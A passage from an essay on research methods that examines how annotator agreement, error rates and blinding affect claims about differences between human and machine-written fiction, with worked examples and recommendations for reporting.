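Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CraftAlign*, used the StoryScope features to guide the rewriting of machine-written stories. They trained a smaller model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, to predict all 304 labels and then tested how well it did. Instead of one pooled value, they used a different measure for each type of answer:

| Type of answer | Number of features | Measure |
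|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 124 | Macro-F1, so rare answers count as much as common ones |
| Yes or no | 44 | Macro-F1 |
| Ordinal | 59 | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
| Numerical scale | 45 | Mean absolute error, the average distance between two ratings |
| Several options allowed | 32 | Jaccard similarity |

They scored each feature separately before averaging within its type, and reported results for human and machine stories separately. This avoids the pooling problem and would show whether the model labels one group of stories worse than the other. StoryScope's human check would have been more informative if it had used the same format.

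The reference labels in this test came from Gemini 3 Flash, so a perfect score would mean only that the small model had reproduced Gemini's labels, including the mistakes. The small model's labels also call for caution because it received at most 1,024 tokens of each story (roughly 770 words), half from the beginning and half from the end. For an average StoryScope story, that leaves out more than 80% of the text. Its labels still separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 93%, compared with 95% for Gemini's labels. The small model can't detect a subplot or flashback in text it never receives, so much of the information that separates the two groups must be available from the first and last pages.

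Yang and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on Gemini's labels. They used the features to choose revisions meant to make machine-written stories more like human ones, and showed eight reviewers 20 sets of five versions. Asked to pick the two in each set that most resembled natural human writing, the reviewers picked the guided revisions 45.6% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the unrevised machine stories and 73.8% for the human originals. Revisions based on randomly chosen features did about as well as no revision. So at least some of the features capture something that readers notice, although they include prose style as well as plot.

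### When the human labels are uncertain

In the StoryScope check, average human–model agreement (0.84) was higher than human–human agreement (0.74). *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why such a gap can appear even when the model doesn't label stories more reliably than people do.

One of their examples uses a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The example compares the majority human label with the majority of 20 answers from an older Claude model, with items sorted by how far the people agreed. The values are Krippendorff's alpha.

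| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match people as well as they match each other. But on the items that all five people found clear, it gave a different answer about 11% of the time. The hard items hide this because people disagree on them so often that the model can easily look better. Elangovan and colleagues show this with labels chosen at random. If two people disagree on an item, a third label can't do worse than they did, since it matches either one of them or neither.

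The second row is a little unfair to the model. The human agreement of 1.00 is guaranteed because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement, and a sixth person probably wouldn't have matched the other five every time. The other rows favor the model, because a majority of five labels is less noisy than one person's label. Still, the model's 11% miss rate on clear cases is a problem that isn't visible in the overall values of 0.70 and 0.72.

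The StoryScope percentages allow a rough version of the same test. The two annotators agreed on 76.85% of the items, and on at most 2.7% of all items they agreed on an answer other than the model's. So when the annotators agreed, the model gave the same answer at least 96% of the time. This is much better than Claude's result and is the strongest evidence for the StoryScope labels, provided that the annotators worked without seeing the model's answers.

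Elangovan and colleagues also argue that chance-corrected agreement coefficients are poorly suited to models, because chance correction is designed for people who sometimes guess, whereas a model's mistakes tend to be systematic. When the model Mistral Large rated the coherence of the SummEval summaries, it never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, while the human experts' median rating was 5 for over 24% of them. This difference is visible in a chart of the ratings but not in the model's alpha of 0.49 with the experts. Elangovan and colleagues recommend sorting the results by how much the human raters agreed, reporting several kinds of measure and plotting the labels.

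### Checks that are harder to pass

People who see a model's answer may accept it because it is plausible. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a model extracted the main events from stories, and three annotators judged 408 candidates without knowing which ones came from the model. The other candidates were controls, some easy to reject and some hard. At least two annotators accepted 91.9% of the model's events, 28.6% of the hard controls and 4.9% of the easy ones. Without the controls, the 91.9% could have meant that the annotators accepted nearly everything. The test doesn't measure how many main events the model missed.

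Piper and Bagga included a trap question, which asked whether each passage focuses on how the characters' emotions influence the weather. This should never be true, and GPT-4 correctly labeled it as not present every time. This result rules out random guessing but not subtler mistakes.

Researchers need to keep the labels they use to develop a method separate from the ones they use to test it. If they reword a prompt until the model's answers match 200 human labels, its agreement on those 200 will be too high. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), the researchers split the human-labeled passages into two parts, using one to validate a large language model and the other to test NarraBERT, the model that labeled the full corpus. More than one person labeled about 120 passages for agency and for setting, so model–human agreement could be compared with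 human–human agreement.

A proper check of StoryScope could be limited to 30 of its 304 features, because Russell and colleagues found that these core features are enough to separate human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 84.8%. If two annotators labeled them in 200 stories, half of them human-written, the margin of error for agreement on each feature would be at most seven percentage points. Each annotator would have to read about 950,000 words, which takes roughly 63 hours at 250 words a minute, and give 6,000 answers.

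## What annotator agreement supports in claims about machine-written text

A newspaper might sum up the study by Tian and colleagues as "machine stories avoid unhappy endings". That summary is several steps removed from the readers' labels. Three readers each choose an arc for a plot, and the researchers merge their choices into one. The researchers then sort the arcs into those that end well and those that end badly, and compare the shares in human and GPT-4 plots. Finally, the newspaper generalizes from about 238 synopses by one version of GPT-4 to all machine stories.

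Annotator agreement matters most for estimating the share of stories that follow each arc, because those shares would be mostly noise if readers rarely chose the same arc. Comparing human and machine stories also depends on whether readers make the same mistakes on both, and generalizing to machine-written text as a whole depends on which models people have tested. Neither kappa nor rho measures readers' mistakes on each kind of story or the range of models tested.

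### Equal errors shrink a gap

An annotator who labels stories as ending badly or not can go wrong in two ways. Sensitivity is the share of unhappy stories that the annotator catches, and specificity is the share of other stories that the annotator correctly leaves out. (Both assume that every story has a right answer, which is a simplification for fiction.) The share of stories that get the label is

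labeled share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 25% of human plots and 2% of machine plots really end badly, and annotators have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on both:

human plots: 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 25%

machine plots: 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.6%

A true gap of 23 points shows up as a gap of 18.4 points. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives the general rule:

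measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor here is 0.80. It can't exceed 1, so errors that are equal on both sources can make a difference look smaller but can't create one.

The factor is also related to kappa. If two annotators have the same error rates, make independent mistakes and use the label about as often as it applies, kappa is the square of the factor. The square root of kappa then gives the part of the gap that survives:

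| Kappa | Part of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 |

A study can still detect a large difference when annotators agree only moderately, but at a kappa of 0.40 it needs roughly 2.5 times as many stories as it would with perfect labels.

Equal errors distort other quantities more. In the example, human plots really end badly 12.5 times as often as machine plots, but the labels give a ratio of 3.8. Annotators label 6.6% of machine plots unhappy, but only 1.7 percentage points of that come from plots that really end badly. About three out of four machine plots labeled unhappy actually end well, so labels good enough to compare averages would be of little use for picking out the machine's sad stories.

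Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, study how training changes a model's fiction, using a classifier that they report makes equal errors on human and model text. They cut stories off partway through and had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B, from successive stages of its training, finish them. The classifier then labeled the main emotion in each sentence. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.68, and it undercounted intense emotions such as surprise and conflict. Because it undercounted them to the same degree in human and model text, the real gaps are probably larger than the measured ones. The kappa couldn't have shown that the undercounting was equal, so they had to compare the classifier's errors on the two kinds of text.

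### Unequal errors can create one

Suppose that 10% of the plots from both sources have unhappy endings, but annotators are more likely to label an ending unhappy when the plot is human-written. Their sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 on human plots, but 0.60 and 0.99 on machine plots. They label 18% of the human plots unhappy and 6.9% of the machine plots, an 11-point gap even though the true rates are equal.

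The table adds the agreement that two such annotators would reach if their mistakes were independent.

| | Equal errors: human | Equal errors: machine | Unequal errors: human | Unequal errors: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots that really end badly | 25% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Plots labeled unhappy | 25% | 6.6% | 18% | 6.9% |
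| Observed agreement | 87% | 90% | 82% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

A reader who compared only the kappas would doubt the wrong study. With equal errors, kappa is much lower for machine plots because so few of them end badly. With unequal errors, the kappas are fairly close even though the gap is false.

A shared expectation could raise agreement among annotators, because they would make the same mistakes. If everyone on the panel decides doubtful endings by whether the plot seems machine-written, they can agree perfectly.

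Some of the published examples have ambiguous endings. GPT-4's version of *Fair Play* ends with the couple exposing their corrupt boss and moving to the countryside, but its last three sentences hint that someone is still watching them. It is labeled "Man in a Hole", but a reader who counts the hint as a final fall would choose "Oedipus". The film's own synopsis is labeled "Riches to Rags", although the heroine keeps her job, makes her fiancé apologize at knifepoint and smiles in the last sentence. Both labels are reasonable, but others are possible.

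We can estimate how biased readers would have to be to produce the published differences. If human and GPT-4 plots really ended badly equally often, and readers labeled the human plots correctly, they must have caught only one in five of GPT-4's unhappy endings. That's hard to believe of plots that close with sunsets and grateful locals, so readers' shared expectations are a poor explanation for the gap in endings. Those expectations are a plausible explanation for the gap in complexity, because readers could have produced GPT-4's smaller share of "Double Man in a Hole" plots by missing two in five of its second setbacks, which tend to be mild.

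Models that judge stories can also make errors that depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the story. Xia and colleagues tested reward models, which score text to train other models, on pairs of stories in which the preferred story was human-written. The reward models did significantly worse on these pairs than on pairs of two machine-written stories, which suggests that they favor machine text. Several such models could agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

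### Can researchers hide the source?

The usual protection against shared expectations is blinding, meaning that annotators don't know who wrote each text. For machine-written text, removing the author's name may not be enough.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people judged whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by a person or a model. Half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro to match the title and length of a human article. Four people who didn't use language models for writing were close to guessing. In the first batch, they identified 57% of the machine articles and labelled about half of the human ones as machine-written, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. The majority vote of five people who often used models for writing or editing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, and it stayed accurate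 when the researchers paraphrased the machine text or told the model how to avoid detection.

The researchers selected annotators for this skill, although the title suggests that it comes with regular use. They recruited ten more people with editing experience who frequently used models, and only four passed both screening tests. One of the final five annotators caught 17% of the articles by o1-pro, and none when the model had instructions for sounding human. So a typical panel wouldn't identify every text, but it could easily include someone who identifies most of them.

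The evidence on fiction is more limited. In a pilot with 30 stories from Reddit and 30 by a model, the four inexperienced readers identified 62.5% of the machine stories on average. The published averages imply that the one expert identified 29 of 30. The clues were often superficial, such as the Reddit writers' use of capitals and "u" for "you".

The experts' clues are the bigger problem for studies of endings. Russell and colleagues compiled a detection guide from the experts' explanations, and it lists neat conclusions and an uplifting tone toward the end as signs of machine text. A reader who relies on these clues can infer from a happy ending that a machine wrote the story, or expect a happy ending because they believe a machine wrote it. The guide also lists "vibrant" and "testament" as typical machine words, and both appear in GPT-4's version of *The Dark and the Wicked*.

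Cleaning up the prose wouldn't fully hide a story's source. For StoryScope, Russell and colleagues (Russell is the lead author of both studies) had Gemini rewrite clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories. A classifier using plot-level features still separated the edited stories from human ones with a macro-F1 of 93.9%, down from 95.5%. If a classifier can recognize the source from the plot alone, some readers probably can too.

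Researchers can still measure the effect of the expectation. They could ask annotators to guess the source after labeling each story, then check whether stories with the same kind of ending get different labels depending on the guess. A better test is to mix in decoys, such as machine plots that the researchers gave unambiguously unhappy endings and human plots with clearly happy ones. Researchers can then measure annotators' sensitivity on each source, and fifty unhappy decoys from each source would be enough to detect a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60.

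Recruiting people who rarely use language models would also help, since they already seem nearly unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. But such people are likely to get harder to find.

### Coarse claims are safer

"Riches to Rags" and "Oedipus" are one of Tian and colleagues' hard pairs. The guidelines distinguish a gradual decline from a sharp downward turn at the end, and careful readers can easily disagree about which they have read. By the counts that fit the published percentages, 30 human plots are "Riches to Rags" and 19 are "Oedipus". If readers couldn't tell the two arcs apart, they would give each label to about 24 or 25 plots. "Riches to Rags" would no longer look more common, but the two arcs together would still account for 49 human plots and 7 by GPT-4.

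Disagreement about a plot's arc weakens a claim about endings only when one annotator's choice implies a happy ending and the other's an unhappy one. Two of Tian and colleagues' annotators probably disagreed on the arc of about 30 in every 100 plots. If 5 of those disagreements were about whether the ending was happy, kappa for happy against unhappy endings would be about 0.82. With 10 it would be 0.64, and with 15 it would be 0.46. The published agreement of 0.62 is compatible with all three values.

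The same reasoning applies to pacing. The labeled climax of *Fair Play* comes 94% of the way through the human synopsis and 69% of the way through GPT-4's. Readers of the same plot rarely differ by that much, since most readers in the accuracy test placed the climax within three sentences of the reference, or about 8% of a synopsis. A claim that machine climaxes come one sentence earlier would need more care, because readers could produce that difference by slightly favoring the earlier of two candidate sentences in plots that seem machine-written.

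### Averages, single stories, authorship and quality

Fairly noisy labels can support a claim about averages, such as that GPT-4's plots end badly less often, if the errors are similar for both sources and the sample is large enough. Tian and colleagues found a 23-point gap in unhappy endings, with a margin of about seven points either way from sampling error alone.

A panel's average reliability doesn't show that its label on any one story is right. A claim about a single story therefore needs several readers of that story, and a two-to-one split among them is weak support.

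Some properties belong to a set of stories rather than to any single one. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and had it write 100 endings. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's endings, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery. Three annotators who read just one of these endings might agree that it was original, because the repetition is visible only to someone who reads many of them.

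Authorship claims are different because they have a correct answer, so the relevant numbers are error rates on texts of known origin, not agreement. Even a large difference in averages is weak evidence of who wrote a given story. In an equal mix of human and GPT-4 plots with endings in Tian and colleagues' proportions, a plot with a happy ending is by GPT-4 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Error rates also have to be very low if machine text is rare. One of the five expert detectors caught 88% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. If one in twenty submissions to a magazine were machine-written, 72% of the submissions that this person flagged would be by people.

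Claims about quality are the hardest of these to support, because labels such as "early climax" describe a story without judging it. They also need evidence that readers mind such features. In interviews with Tian and colleagues, one annotator complained that characters in the machine stories make a plan and everything goes to plan, and that conflicts end with "talking it out". This is useful evidence, but it comes from very few people.

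Ratings also depend on the criterion. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, stories by GPT-5.5 scored higher than human stories for coherence on a five-point scale (95% intervals of 4.51 to 4.61 and 4.06 to 4.26) but lower for surprise (2.34 to 2.48 and 2.60 to 2.82). Whether the model writes better stories therefore depends on how much someone values each quality. In a smaller test, people rated eight suspense openings, and the intervals for human and unaided model writing overlapped on every criterion.

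The choice of judge also matters. In *Spoiler Alert*, stories by leading models had the lowest narrative tension of any collection tested, measured by how easily a model could predict their endings. Model judges with scoring rubrics still rated them above professional fiction. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing tool, cites a blind experiment in which judges with graduate-level training in writing found that models fine-tuned on particular authors could write short passages in those authors' styles. So a claim that machine prose is worse needs to specify the model, how people used it and who judged the results.

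### How far the GPT-4 findings reach

Tian and colleagues' annotators read only plots by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers chose as one of the most powerful models of the time. They wrote that they believed their conclusions would apply to other models, but they hadn't tested this.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 50 Reddit story prompts and 50 summaries of television episodes. They cut each story at many points, had the model write 20 alternative continuations from each point, and had GPT-4 check whether the story's next plot developments appeared in them. A development that appears often gets a low uniqueness score. Human stories scored higher than either model's on both datasets. Llama 3's plots scored almost as low against GPT-4's continuations as against its own, so the two models were using much of the same material.

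They measured how sharply the uniqueness score falls right after a surprising development. It fell by 7.8% to 11.3% in the models' stories and by 0.4% to 3.7% in people's. Reading the stories, they found that the falls usually marked hasty resolutions that left suspenseful threads hanging. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 rushes the end of a story.

All the continuations came from models, so the uniqueness score measures how unlike a model's writing a story is. Twenty people continuing the same prompt might also repeat one another, but the study didn't test this. Four judges rated how surprising 159 story segments were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, and each judge's ratings correlated with the average of the other three at between 0.38 and 0.49. These figures are puzzling because, by the usual averaging formula, an alpha of 0.68 should give a correlation of about 0.77.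 The uniqueness score correlated with the judges' average at 0.55, which is higher than any single judge's correlation with the other three but far too low for the score to replace the judges.

Later studies suggest that predictable, neatly resolved plots are common well beyond GPT-4:

- *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found one basic plot structure in stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for different national cultures.
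- In *CASPER in the Machine*, which covers eight models from four families, machine-written characters were more likely than human-written ones to reach a definite conclusion.
- In StoryScope, 47% of the stories by five recent models resolved through inner understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of human stories.
- Li and colleagues found that OLMo's continuations of *New Yorker* stories moved between topics more evenly than the originals. The unevenness was 8% below the human level before any training as an assistant and about 22% below it afterward.

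Some of this supports Tian and colleagues' guess that training on human preferences flattens stories, although in OLMo part of the difference was there from the start. But machine-written stories aren't flat in every way. In *CASPER in the Machine*, their characters changed more over a story than human-written characters did.

The evidence on happy endings is weaker. A tidy ending can be sad, and in StoryScope, Gemini had the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings. None of these later studies had people label the arcs and turning points of both human and newer machine plots, so the original findings on early climaxes and a lack of unhappy arcs still rest mainly on GPT-4.

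Models also differ from one another. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), GPT-4.1 used settings as places for action about as often as human writers did throughout a story, while Llama 3.3 did so less and less as a story went on. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly choose 20 out of 200 story ingredients for a plot. Under the plainest instructions, two runs of GPT-5 shared about nine ingredients, two runs of GPT-4.1 about five and two runs of Alibaba's Qwen-Max about three, while random choices would share two. The models only planned stories in this test, but GPT-5 was clearly more repetitive than GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company.

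Human fiction varies too. Li and colleagues labeled 41% of the sentences in the *New Yorker* continuations as surprise, curiosity or conflict, but only 23% of those from a self-publishing site. The same machine stories can therefore look much flatter than human fiction or only slightly flatter, depending on which human stories they are compared with.

### What a study should publish

A study that compares human and machine stories should report agreement separately for each source and each feature. These values can't prove that the errors are equal, as the kappas of 0.64 and 0.20 in the equal-error example show. If the study also reports the observed agreement and the frequency of each label, a reader can work out why the values differ.

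Each value also needs an interval, calculated by resampling whole stories, because labels from the same story aren't independent. The intervals will often be wide where precision matters. In Tian and colleagues' sample, only about 14 of GPT-4's plots had unhappy arcs. If annotators identified 85% of the unhappy endings in a group that size, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

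A confusion table shows which labels annotators mix up. Sedaghat Payam published one for an automatic method that decides whether a writing prompt already constrains a narrative feature, such as the point of view:

| | Human label: constrained | Human label: open |
|---|---|---|
| Method: constrained | 165 | 45 |
| Method: open | 31 | 179 |

Readers can calculate a sensitivity of 0.84, a specificity of 0.80 and a shrinking factor of 0.64 from these four numbers. Sedaghat Payam also reports that 53 of the 76 errors were close to the method's cutoff, where it was right only 62% of the time. The sample deliberately includes many such cases, so these rates don't apply to the whole collection, but they show where the method fails. For story arcs, the equivalent is a seven-by-seven table for each source, which would show how many disagreements were between happy and unhappy endings.

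Researchers should follow Plank's advice and release every annotator's labels. The release should include an anonymous code for each annotator, any guesses about the source and the labels from before any discussion. Others can then recalculate agreement with a different coefficient, merge categories or look for consistently strict annotators. Sedaghat Payam, by contrast, kept the final labels for the 400 recoded stories but not the original coding sheets, so nobody can now count how many of the AI tool's suggestions the review changed.
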